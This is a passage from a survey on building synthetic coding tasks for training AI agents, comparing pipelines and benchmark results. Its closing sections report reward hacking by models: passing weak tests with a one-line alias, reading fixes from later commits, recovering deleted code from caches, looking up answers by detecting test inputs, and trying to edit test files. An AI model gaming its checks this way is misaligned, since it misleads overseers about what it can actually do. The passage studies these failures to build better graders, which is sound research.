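For each of these projects, a model reads the introductory file and suggests five search keywords. The pipeline uses them to find up to 20 related projects, collects their pull requests with linked issues, and drops those that have no counterpart in the target project. A model then reduces each issue to an abstract description of what should happen and what goes wrong. The description leaves out file and variable names, which would lead the next models to look for files that don't exist.

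One agent uses the description to write a new test, which must pass on the unmodified target project. A second agent edits the project's code to make that test fail. Reversing that edit gives the reference solution. A model then uses the original issue, the new test and the reference solution to write the task statement.

Each bug comes with its own test, so this method can break code that the project's existing tests don't cover and can hide the test from the solver. As released, SWE-smith can't do either, because it depends on existing tests and leaves the failing ones where the solver can run them.

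On 400 hand-picked issues, the method produced a valid task 46% of the time. It worked for 68% of the Python issues but only 28% of the Rust ones, where the edited code often didn't compile. Three people compared the 184 valid tasks with the original issues and reached a majority verdict on 177. They judged 156 of those at least moderately faithful, so about one in eight had turned into a different problem.

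The full collection has 60,671 tasks. Fine-tuning on 12,456 recordings raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 6.2% to 52.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but nearly half of the recordings came from SWE-rebench tasks. With 4,096 recordings of mirrored tasks alone, the model reached 35.6%. SWE-smith reached 40.2% with the same base model and somewhat more recordings, but it used a different harness and test settings. These results therefore don't show whether borrowed issues make better training tasks than invented bugs.

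### Training a model to make bugs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind SWE-Universe) use real bugs in a more general way in *SWE-at-Scale*, by training a model to introduce new ones. They filter more than 134,000 fixes from existing collections and reverse 13,407 of them, from 688 projects. Each reversed fix becomes a training example, with the repaired file as input and the patch that brings the bug back as the target output. After fine-tuning on these examples, a 9-billion-parameter model can propose a way to break any working file.

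In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and another model makes the edit. The description reads like an ordinary request and doesn't mention a bug, which keeps the second model's biases about what bugs look like out of the edit.

The team compared these models with earlier methods on the same files from the SWE-bench Verified projects, allowing up to five tries per file. SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable bug for 94.0% of the files. The direct version did so for 72.6%, about the same as the best result from rewriting functions. FeatAdd produced usable bugs much less often and used about 2.3 million tokens (word fragments a model reads or writes) per task, compared with about 17,000 for the direct version.

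They also sorted bugs by type in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-smith and their own tasks, and found that theirs cover a more balanced range of types than SWE-smith's. Some of this balance arises because they sampled the fixes in the training set to even out the types as far as they could. Faulty logic and mismatched interfaces were still the most common types. A balanced mix isn't necessarily realistic, since there is no reason to expect real bugs to be evenly spread across types.

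The evidence on repeated use is more convincing. In 200 tries on each of 50 files, 88% of the trained model's usable patches were distinct, compared with 62% for an ordinary model asked to write bugs. The trained model's bugs in a single file were as varied as if they were split evenly among about four types, compared with just over two for the ordinary model. Models trained on 2,000 fixes made more varied bugs when the fixes came from 100 projects than when they came from five.

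Three software engineers compared the generated bugs with real ones and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter at work. They chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases for the direct version and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. A score above 50% probably means that the generated bugs look more typical, since they can't be more real than bugs that happened.

Four recent models solved between 17% and 37% of the SWE-at-Scale+ tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Some of this difficulty could come from vague task statements, which the checks don't rule out because they require only a broken test and a non-trivial change. Chen and colleagues trained only the models that make bugs and didn't train a solver on the resulting tasks, so the tasks' usefulness for training is still unknown. *SWE-growth* (2026) also starts by teaching a model to inject bugs from reversed fixes,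 then trains it jointly with a model that repairs them, which raises the concern that the bugs will become unrealistic.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model on bugs injected into machine-learning code. An expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real projects. Fine-tuning on recordings made the model worse at general tasks, but reinforcement learning reversed the damage. After training on bugs of all difficulties, the model solved significantly more issues than the original model on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. After training on only easy or only hard bugs, it solved fewer than the original. So training on injected bugs can help a model fix real ones, but there is still no good comparison of ways to make bugs for reinforcement learning.

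### Whether a reverted fix is mined or synthetic

Suppose a programmer fixed the blank last page three years ago. SWE-bench's method would use the library as it was just before the fix. People wrote all of that code, so the task is mined. SWE-smith's method keeps today's library and has a model put the old fault back. This task is synthetic because a model made the starting code. The library never existed with both the old fault and the three years of later changes. The same would be true if a simple script had managed to undo the fix.

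A task made by reverting a pull request is still close to a mined one, because a programmer made the mistake and people wrote the tests and the repaired code. About 30% of SWE-smith's reverted pull requests also have a linked issue that could serve as the task statement. Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django in this way and succeeded with 92. In 84 of these, the restored bug broke exactly the same tests as the original. In the other eight, it broke only some of them, because the project had since removed the rest.

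It therefore makes sense to group reverted fixes with mined tasks when judging how closely tasks resemble real work, because both are biased towards changes that somebody reported or merged. Reverted fixes still need the same quality checks as other synthetic tasks, since the model may have restored only part of the fault and an old issue may describe behaviour that has since changed. Memorisation is a risk for both mined and synthetic tasks, since the solution to almost any injected bug is the project's public code.

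SWE-Mirror's tasks differ more from mined tasks, because only the idea of the problem comes from a real issue. In SWE-at-Scale, a new bug can't be traced to any particular fix.

### How the issue text can give the bug away

No user ever ran into an injected bug, so a model usually has to write the report. In SWE-smith, this model sees the patch that caused the bug. Its instructions tell it to describe how to reproduce the problem without explaining the cause, but a model that has seen the faulty lines can easily reveal the cause anyway. For the pagination bug, it might write "`page_items` no longer treats page numbers below 1 as page 1," which names the function and practically states the fix. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes this as a common problem with small, local edits. The failing test is close to the damaged code, and the description often includes details that reveal the cause.

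Kim and colleagues show how much the wording of a task statement can affect the solve rate. They wrote three statements for one task, finding the narrowest interval that contains a given share of the data, and kept the code, tests and reference solution the same. The first and shortest statement named the class, the failing input and the resulting error, and their model solved the task every time. The second, which was much longer, described the required behaviour precisely but didn't say where the fault was, and the model succeeded half the time. The third didn't say whether the endpoints belong to the interval, and the model never succeeded. In group-relative training, only the second statement would have produced a learning signal.

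If a task leaks the bug's location, the model also gets no practice at finding bugs. The 32-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained needed that practice, since more than half of its failures came from running out of steps or budget, often while it was still looking for the bug or trying to reproduce it.

Another experiment compared four kinds of problem statement on the same set of reverted pull requests. After fine-tuning, the scores were 7.8% with the original issues, 7.7% with model-written issues, 7.3% with the code and output of a failing test, and 6.4% with fixed templates, most of which named the faulty file. These differences are within the margin of error, but the models' behaviour differed more clearly. The model trained on statements containing a test had learned to skip reproducing the bug, because the test made that step unnecessary. It tried to reproduce the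 bug in only 127 of the 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 for the model trained on model-written issues.

One remedy is to hide the patch from the model that writes the issue. Sonwane and colleagues gave the model only the output of the failing tests, but the resulting issues can be too vague. One of their sample issues, for a library that splits URLs into parts, reports that three documentation examples fail but the library itself seems to work, and doesn't include the examples' expected output. SWE-Hub instead has a separate agent write the issue under strict rules against leaks, and Kim and colleagues rewrite a problem statement if their model solves the task too often or too rarely.

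A carefully written problem statement doesn't help much if the solver can find the bug by running the project's tests, as it can in SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues suggest deleting the failing tests from the solver's copy before using the tasks for evaluation. This would also make the tasks better practice for finding bugs.

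## Tasks made by removing features or writing whole projects

The hard part of fixing a planted bug is finding the few wrong lines in a library where nearly all the code is still correct. To add a feature, a programmer has to decide which functions to write and where to connect them to the existing code. To create tasks that train this skill, developers remove a finished feature from a working project and ask a model to write it again. They can also remove the whole project, or have a model invent a new one.

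Solutions to these tasks are usually longer. The reference solutions in CodeMidas, a collection described below, have a median of 142 lines, compared with 24 or fewer for SWE-smith's single bugs. What counts as correct is also less obvious, because these tasks don't come with a human fix. The standard has to come from the project's existing tests, the behaviour of the removed code or, in an invented project, a model's own plan.

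### Removing a feature while the rest still runs

Suppose the pagination library, with its page counter repaired, also writes a label under each page:

```python
def clamp_page(page, last):
    return max(1, min(page, last))

def page_label(items, page, per_page):
    last = page_count(items, per_page)
    return f"Page {clamp_page(page, last)} of {last}"
```

One of the library's tests asks for page nine of a list that has only three pages:

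```python
def test_label_past_end():
    assert page_label(21, 9, 10) == "Page 3 of 3"
```

*SWE-Flow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the tests to decide what to remove. A program runs every test and records which of the project's functions it calls, directly or through other functions. The earlier test `test_exact_multiple` uses only `page_count`, while the label test uses all three functions. The program starts with the tests that use the fewest functions, and each test that requires new functions adds a step to a schedule for writing them. In this library, the first step is to write `page_count`, and the second is to write `page_label` and `clamp_page` with `page_count` already in place.

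To create the second task, the program empties `page_label`, because the test calls it by name, and a model writes a description to go inside. The program deletes `clamp_page` completely, because the test reaches it only through `page_label`. This is all that remains of the two functions:

```python
def page_label(items, page, per_page):
    """Return a label such as "Page 2 of 3" for a valid page."""
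```

The solver has to keep this name and these arguments but can organise the rest of the code freely. A model writes the task statement from the test that the library's programmers wrote, and the same test grades the solution. The deleted code serves as the reference solution.

Zhang and colleagues made 16,061 training tasks from 62 popular Python projects this way. The tasks are mostly small. In the 12 projects held back for testing, the average step involves one to about five functions, nearly always in a single file. Merging consecutive steps produces larger tasks, and merging all of them produces the task of writing the whole project. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the steps is artificial and doesn't show how the developers worked.

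The evidence for training on these tasks is limited. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the reference solutions and tested it on early steps from the held-back projects. When the model answered with search-and-replace edits, its success rate rose from 46% to 76% on the date library arrow but stayed at 50% on the image library Pillow. They did not test it on real issues, and they mention reinforcement learning only as a possible use.

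*SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tracing to build a benchmark of much larger tasks in six languages. It stubs out every function that a test file uses, and keeps the removal if all the file's tests passed before and at least one fails afterwards. It then combines the removals for up to nine test files. The median task has 35 missing functions, and its reference solution changes 433 lines in ten files. The best of 12 models solved 37.8% of the 600 tasks on its first attempt.

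Some of this difficulty comes from putting several jobs into one task. In 229 of the 484 combined tasks, the missing functions fall into groups that share no traced function, and the solver fails the task if it gets any group wrong. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of five independent jobs would complete all five 33% of the time. One patch passed 128 of 141 test points and still counted as a failure. Yu and colleagues suggest giving partial reward according to how much of the missing code is associated with the passing tests. In group-relative training, this could provide a learning signal even when every attempt in a group fails, but they haven't trained a model with it.

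An agent can choose which feature to remove more freely than a tracing program can. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026 by Cursor, the code editor company, describes giving an agent a codebase with many tests. The agent deletes code and files to remove particular tested features while keeping the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the features, and the tests determine its reward. Cursor needed harder tasks because its model had begun to solve most of its training problems. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version, but feature deletion was one of several methods, and Cursor gives no separate result for it. The model sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files, so the deletion needs to be thorough. Systems in which a model sets its own tasks also use code removal.

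An agent asked to delete a feature might only switch off a setting and leave the code in place, or it might break something else that the feature needs. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) guards against both problems in a benchmark made from 26 web applications. A model rejects superficial deletions, and a script checks that a user can still do everything that comes before the missing feature. For example, if the missing feature is editing a card on a board, creating the card must still work. The grader replays a recorded series of browser actions and checks the results. GPT-6 Astra solved all the tasks with one missing feature, but only 64% of those with eight missing features that build on one another. Claude Opus 5 fell from 96% to 32%. Changing the number of missing features is therefore a convenient way to control difficulty.

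Another method is to remove a feature that a known pull request added. *Change2Task* (2026) gives an example from Towncrier, a tool that compiles release notes. The pipeline removes only that feature from the current code, much as SWE-smith puts an old bug back, but the solver has to write a feature instead of fixing a bug.

SWE-Flow and Cursor's method check solutions with tests that people had written before anyone thought of making a task. *SWE-Dev*, a collection with 14,000 training tasks for feature development, also relies on developers' tests. But such tests cover only what the developers chose to check, and they can reject good solutions for the same reasons as in mined tasks. For the Beam model, Reflection removed each feature's tests along with its code and used hidden integration tests designed to accept other implementations, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The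 project's remaining tests had to pass after the deletion, which shows that the rest of the project still works but not what the missing feature should do.

### Source code as the only input

A project with no tests, issues or useful history can still supply tasks if its code runs. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, mainly at Xiaomi, 2026) uses the source code as its only task-specific input and has agents create everything else.

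The first agent searches the project for features with visible results, such as a command or a public library function. It traces the calls to find the code that implements a feature, removes the core of that code and adjusts the rest to make a sensible starting point. It also writes a task statement that specifies the inputs, the observable behaviour and the names of any public functions, but leaves the internal design to the solver.

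Another stage produces the tests by running the original code. For the page label, an agent would call the old function with various inputs and record that 21 entries with a request for page nine give "Page 3 of 3". The agent turns a recorded result into an exact test only where the statement determines the answer. For example, if the statement requires a certain type of error but not its wording, the test checks only the type. An agent then reviews every check and loosens any that the statement doesn't justify. If a check depends on a private function and the behaviour can't be tested from outside, the pipeline rejects the task.

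Each task then runs in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in two containers with the starting code and pass in four with the original code restored. Agents also remove compiled files, caches and old tests that could reveal the answer.

The remaining filters use attempts by models:

- An agent searches the environment for leaked material that would let it skip the work.
- A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed.
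- A frontier model makes several attempts, and the task survives only if some pass and some fail.

The last filter removes tasks that are too easy or too hard for that model, but it also catches some broken tasks. If every attempt passes, the tests may be weak, and if every attempt fails, the task statement may omit a requirement.

Ye and colleagues ended up with 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. This is fewer than two tasks per codebase, compared with nearly 400 in SWE-smith. About two-thirds of the reference solutions change at least two files.

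This method treats the old program's behavior as correct wherever the statement mentions it, so bugs in the old program can become requirements. For example, the page-label code above returns "Page 1 of 0" for an empty list, which no user would want. An agent that reads this code could put that label into both the statement and the tests, and a reviewer that compares the two would find that they agree. A few such bugs probably do little harm in training, because the solver still practices meeting a stated requirement.

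Ye and colleagues then used the tasks for reinforcement learning, with 32 attempts per task. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose scores rose on all five benchmarks they tried. These three have exact figures:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Changing existing projects | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from a compiled copy and its documentation | 4.5% | 21.5% |
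| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs at the command line | 63.7% | 72.2% |

DeepSWE here is a benchmark, not the agent of the same name. The ProgramBench figures are the share of programs that pass at least 95% of their tests. The other two benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro and a code-translation set from *RepoZero* (Zhang, 2026), in which a model must reimplement a repository so that it behaves like the original.

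The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE suggest that practice at building features also helps with repairs, since the training tasks contain no planted bugs. Ye and colleagues didn't train the same model on mined tasks or injected bugs, so their results don't show whether CodeMidas tasks work better than either.

They did compare different amounts and qualities of their own tasks. The unfiltered sample in this table did not go through the cleaning, the container checks or any of the filters based on solution attempts.

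| Training tasks | DeepSWE | 200 held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| About 8,000, unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 1,000, filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000, filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545, filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |

A thousand filtered tasks did at least as well as 8,000 unfiltered ones on both measures. On SWE-Bench Pro, though, the full filtered set beat the unfiltered sample by only 0.6 points. It is unclear which filter helped most, because the unfiltered tasks went through none of them.

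The evidence that more tasks help is weaker than it looks. The learning curves for this comparison cover 70 updates. If each update uses 32 tasks, as the training settings suggest, the model saw at most 2,240 tasks. Both of the larger sets would contain more tasks than that, so the model would have trained on about the same number of different tasks with either one. The difference in scores between these two sets could then easily be due to chance.

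The model also read or searched files more often before its first edit, about 40 times late in training, up from 27, and it showed a similar increase on SWE-Bench Pro. Attempts in which it wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task, although this doesn't prove the checks caused the difference.

### Rebuilding a whole project

Some tasks go further and remove all of a project's source code. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a pipeline that gives the solver a written specification, a list of public interfaces and a workspace with the necessary libraries installed. A script checks that the interface list includes every name the project's tests import. The collection has 10,159 environments, and the median original project has 4,200 lines of code in 26 files.

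The grader starts out as the project's own tests. But an agent may then revise the original code, the specification and the tests together, for up to 12 rounds, to increase a score:

$$Q = A \cdot C \cdot S$$

$A$ is 1 if the reference project earns full reward and the untouched workspace earns none, and 0 otherwise. $C$ measures how closely the code is connected, as the share of ordered pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through calls. $S$ measures size:

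$$S = \log_{10}(\text{lines of code}) + \log_{10}(1 + \text{direct dependencies}) - 2$$

A project with 4,200 lines and nine dependencies has $S = 3.62 + 1 - 2 = 2.62$. Calculating the score takes little compute because no model has to attempt the task. The drawback is that the standard of correctness becomes partly synthetic, since the agent can change both the reference project and the tests used to check it.

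Fine-tuning on 10,947 recordings raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, where the task is also to write a whole repository from a description. The model improved much less on other kinds of work, from 65.8% to 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 59.7% to 61.0% on the multilingual version. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the revisions, since the same model reached 41.3% on NL2Repo-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified with unrevised environments.

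*MindForge* (2026) also produces fine-tuning data by having a solver rebuild whole programs. The solver gets each program's documentation and a compiled copy, which it can run to see what the program does without reading the code.

### Projects that a model invents

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) uses no real projects. In its pipeline, SWE-Playground, a model first proposes several projects at once, which encourages variety. Each project must run from the command line, have clearly defined inputs and outputs, and require substantial algorithms, such as those in a parser or compiler. It may not rely on an existing library for its main work.

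The model divides each project into at most five phases, then into modules, and finally into tasks about the size of a pull request. For every task, it writes a checklist of the cases the tests should cover. One agent sets up the files, empty functions and container. Another writes the tests from the checklist and runs them to check that they load and fail for the expected reasons.

An agent writes the code only after the tests are written. At first it works from the task description and writes its own checks, but later it may read the real tests. When it finishes, the pipeline restores the original tests, in case the agent edited them, and runs them. Test writing and coding alternate, so each new task builds on code that already works.

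Without an original program, the plan is the only standard of correctness. Zhu and colleagues rely on the tests and the code to check each other, because a mistake in either should make a test fail. This works less well if the agent can read the tests. Suppose the checklist for a new pagination library wrongly says that 20 entries, ten to a page, fill three pages. A test based on it would require three, and the agent could pass by writing the original faulty page counter. Zhu and colleagues let the agent see the tests because the tests are so strict that it would otherwise rarely pass. That strictness suggests that some tests require details the task description leaves open.

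The finished projects can also be used to make three other kinds of task. An agent can add a bug for the solver to fix. It can also add a bug and change the tests so that they no longer detect it, and the solver must then write a test that does. In the third kind, the pipeline removes the body of every function and the solver must rewrite the whole library. Zhu and colleagues did not run the tests on solutions to these library tasks, because passing every test in one attempt was too difficult.

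They collected 704 recordings from 28 projects and used them for fine-tuning, leaving reinforcement learning to future work. The next table compares the resulting models with models fine-tuned on other collections. In SWT-Bench, a model must write a test that reproduces a reported bug, and the coverage score measures how much more of the relevant code the new tests run. In Commit-0, a model must write a whole library. In cells with two numbers, the first is for a model with 7 billion parameters and the second is for one with 32 billion.

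| Training data | Recordings | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWT-Bench solved (%) | SWT-Bench added coverage | Commit-0, 32B only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 / 7.0 | 0.7 / 9.4 | 7.6 / 24.8 | 6.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 10.6 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 3.3 | 5.2 / 10.3 | 7.2 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,300 | 19.0 / 34.4 | 0.7 / 3.3 | 2.7 / 15.0 | 9.5 |
| SWE-smith | 2,000 / 5,000 | 15.2 / 40.2 | 0.0 / 13.8 | 12.3 / 42.2 | 7.5 |
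| SWE-Playground | 704 | 17.0 / 31.2 | 4.5 / 18.1 | 24.2 / 44.2 | 10.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the larger SWE-Playground model is nine points behind the SWE-smith model, which was trained on about seven times as many recordings, but it leads on everything else in the table. Training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym cut the larger model's score for reproducing bugs from 9.4% to 3.3%.

SWE-Playground's efficiency advantage over R2E-Gym is smaller when measured in tokens rather than recordings. It has about a fifth as many recordings, but they are nearly three times as long, so it totals 27.5 million tokens against R2E-Gym's 45.8 million.

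The mix of tasks in its training data could also explain its lead on the other benchmarks, and is a simpler explanation than the invented projects. Of the 704 recordings, 183 are of reproducing bugs, which SWT-Bench tests, and 28 are of writing whole libraries, which Commit-0 tests. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym concentrate on resolving issues. Developers could create the same mix from real projects, but nobody in this comparison tried that.

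The smaller model did better when trained on the full mixture than on bug repair alone. After training on only the 213 bug-repair recordings, it solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding the 280 recordings of ordinary project work left the score at 11.0%. Training on all 704, which added recordings of reproducing bugs and writing libraries, raised it to 17.0%. Practice at those two tasks therefore seems to have helped the model repair bugs as well.

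## Tests that accept wrong solutions and answers left in reach

Wherever a task comes from, its grader can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. Without its pass-to-pass tests, for example, the page-counter task would reward a model for just deleting the `+ 1`. A correct solution can fail when a hidden test calls a function by a new name that the task statement never mentions.

A leak is a separate problem, in which the model copies an answer left in the environment, perhaps in a later commit or a forgotten file. Stronger tests can't stop this, because the copied solution is correct.

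### What standard validation proves

Before training, a script normally runs a task's tests on the starting code, where at least one must fail, and again with the reference solution, where they must pass. Many published tasks fail even this check. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) gives counts for five public collections, including two more sets of mined tasks, SWE-Lego and Multi-SWE. The company, which provides infrastructure for training models, ran the reference solutions in fresh containers, repeated runs to separate unreliable tests from broken ones, and dropped tasks whose tests passed without any edit.

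| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80.4% |

The figure for SWE-rebench V2 overstates the share of faulty tasks because Prime Intellect dropped whole languages in which the container images were broken. Most of the tasks dropped from R2E-Gym had tests that depend on the network or timing.

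A task that passes has shown only that its tests can tell two versions of the code apart. The check says nothing about all the other changes a solver might submit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, give an example from SWE-rebench V2. Python 3.11 changed the name of its class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and an issue asks Amaranth, a library for designing digital hardware, to do the same. Twenty tests fail before the reference solution and pass after it, which looks thorough. But the test file tries to import the name `EnumType`, which doesn't exist yet, so every test in it fails at the start. Apart from the import, only one assertion uses the name. This line passes all 20 tests:

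```python
EnumType = EnumMeta
```

It makes the new name refer to the old class and renames nothing.

Another of their examples comes from the image library Pillow. A function crashes on black-and-white images, and according to the issue, it should flip every pixel instead. The only test that affects the reward calls the function without checking the result, so a model can earn full reward by making the function return the image unchanged.

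### The Arctic-SWE audit

Liu and colleagues, led from the data company Snowflake, searched for such faults in 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Standard validation removed 3,238 of the tasks. In about half of these, the reference solution didn't pass the task's own tests.

An agent running the model Qwen3.8-27B then examined each of the remaining 17,861 tasks, with access to the reference solution and the tests. It checked whether the reference solution fixes the issue, whether the tests cover the issue's requirements, and whether the issue states everything the tests require. The agent had to judge the tests by writing its own patches and running them through the grader used in training, not just by reading the tests. The tests were too loose if a plausible but wrong patch, the kind a solver might write from the issue alone, earned full reward, and too strict if a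 correct patch built differently from the reference solution earned nothing. The agent could add a missing requirement to the issue but couldn't change anything else.

| Outcome | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 3,606 | 6,584 | 10,909 | 21,099 |
| Passed standard validation | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |
| Tests reward a plausible wrong fix | 986 | 1,155 | 3,210 | 5,351 |
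| Tests reject a correct fix | 282 | 1,227 | 1,634 | 3,143 |
| Tests check something else | 28 | 642 | 215 | 885 |
| Reference solution is inadequate | 96 | 499 | 331 | 926 |
| Audit failed | 37 | 9 | 10 | 56 |
| Kept | 2,086 | 1,776 | 3,638 | 7,500 |

Of the tasks that passed standard validation, 30% rewarded a wrong fix and another 18% rejected a correct one. 42% were kept, including 1,233 tasks whose issue the agent had rewritten.

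Scale-SWE had the largest share of loose tests, at 35.5%, even though four doctoral students had judged 94 of 100 of its tasks valid. Its pipeline has a model write the statement from the tests, so the statement usually mentions whatever the tests check. That prevents unfair tests better than it prevents weak ones. The quality filters in SWE-rebench V2 have the same bias, since they check for tests that require too much but not for tests that a wrong patch would pass. Reflection's checks for the Beam model are an exception, because one of its agents tries to pass the tests with an incomplete solution.

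Prime Intellect points out that standard validation can't detect tests that are too strict, because the reference solution passes its own tests by definition. In one rejected task, the help text of a Microsoft Azure tool leaves out an option. A solver can fix this by adding the option to the text the program prints, but the test also requires the function to return the text, so the correct fix receives no reward. Group-relative training makes such a solution less likely whenever another attempt in the group happens to match the hidden requirement.

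The 30% figure depends on a model's judgement that each passing patch was wrong, and nobody independently reran the patches. When the same model later tried to strengthen the tests for these 5,351 tasks, it classified 281 of them as already strong enough. The true share could also be higher, since failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists.

The share of tasks found to be hackable also depends on how capable the attacking model is. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Some of those differences may be harmless. The shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only patches that behave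 differently on an input the issue mentions.

Wrong fixes are much rarer among ordinary successful attempts than these searches might suggest. Rajan ran 873 passing solutions that differed in text from the reference solution, taken from the recordings that Yang and colleagues used to fine-tune their SWE-smith model. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. The same method gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's recordings and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, a newer set from Nvidia. One wrong fix detected the random numbers used in the tests and looked up the expected answers in a hard-coded table. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym recordings came from teacher models that weren't learning from the tests' rewards, so the share could be higher in reinforcement learning.

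### Training on better tasks and better tests

Liu and colleagues then tested whether these faults affect learning. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data and measured its score on SWE-bench Verified.

One comparison used the 7,500 curated tasks and 7,500 others, drawn from the same mix of collections, that had passed standard validation but nearly all failed the audit. According to Snowflake, the curated tasks gave higher scores at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. This overstates what a developer would gain from filtering an ordinary collection, because about two in five validated tasks there are already good, while almost none were in the comparison set.

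The other comparison kept the tasks and changed only the tests. An agent strengthened the tests of 4,909 of the 5,351 loose tasks, typically adding about four per task. The new suite had to fail on the starting code and pass on the reference solution. To keep the tests from being too strict, the agent could test only behaviour that followed from the issue or from how the project already worked. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,889 of these tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. The run with the strengthened tests scored higher at every checkpoint and reached 59.1% after 200 updates, while the run with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 updates.

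Yet by update 250, the model had mastered 29.0% of the tasks with the strengthened tests, compared with 40.9% with the original ones. A task counted as mastered once the model passed it in all eight attempts of a group, and training then dropped it permanently.

The Amaranth task shows how this can happen. Suppose that two of eight attempts really rename the class, three add the one-line alias and three fail completely. Liu and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

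| Attempt | Original tests (5 of 8 pass) | Tests that reject the alias (2 of 8 pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Real rename | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Alias | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Complete failure | −0.625 | −0.25 |

With the original tests, training rewards the alias as much as the real rename. Soon all eight attempts may pass, some with the alias, and training drops the task as mastered. With the strengthened tests, the model becomes less likely to use the alias, and the task stays in training until the model renames the class reliably. The model masters fewer tasks with these tests, but more of what it learns helps on other problems.

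A low mastery figure doesn't by itself show that tasks are good. In the comparison of curated and rejected tasks, the model mastered 35.3% of the curated set and 23.8% of the rejected set. Many of the rejected tasks have tests that fail correct solutions, and a model may never master those tasks.

The gap between 40.9% and 29.0% doesn't measure how many of the original successes were false, because the two models learned from different rewards and so submitted different solutions. Snowflake's summary treats the whole gap as false success, but the paper's interpretation is more cautious. Strengthened tests also make the tasks harder, which might improve training even if the model had never exploited the weak tests. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run per condition.

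A model can still learn from tasks with flawed tests. The same team's model reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on unchanged R2E-Gym tasks. Flawed tests may hardly matter on simple problems. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment with short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points.

### Answers left in the environment

Liu and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to use a leak. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on projects whose histories still contained the later commits, including the fixes. The model looked at later commits in about 5% of its attempts at the tenth update and in 99% by update 200. Doing so raised the average reward by 0.30, so training kept making it more common.

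*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a similar case at the AI company Poolside. During a training run, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump, and they found that the model was reading the fixes in the history.

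*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement-learning run, lists some of the ways published training sets have leaked solutions or test details. SWE-Gym exposed the fix in its history, SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and a coding environment from Xiaomi's MiMo project kept reference implementations on another branch of the repository.

When a pipeline deletes a feature, traces of the old code can survive in files that a programmer would rarely open. Cursor's Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library. These files let the model skip some of the design work it was supposed to practise, although a signature or an interface is only part of a solution, and a programmer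 might reasonably inspect an installed library.

Published releases of a project can leak answers too. Adams and colleagues show an agent trying to download an older release of the library it was repairing to read the original version of the function. If the bug was planted, that release could contain the whole answer.

Kim and colleagues found much less cheating by FrogNano. A text search flagged 21.3% of its attempts as suspicious, for example because the model had looked through commits or edited a test file. A majority of three model judges confirmed only 2.5% as attempted cheating. The confirmed share stayed at or below 3.0% at every checkpoint, while FrogNano's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. None of the attempts to cheat worked. In most of them, the model tried to weaken a test, but the grader restored the original before scoring.

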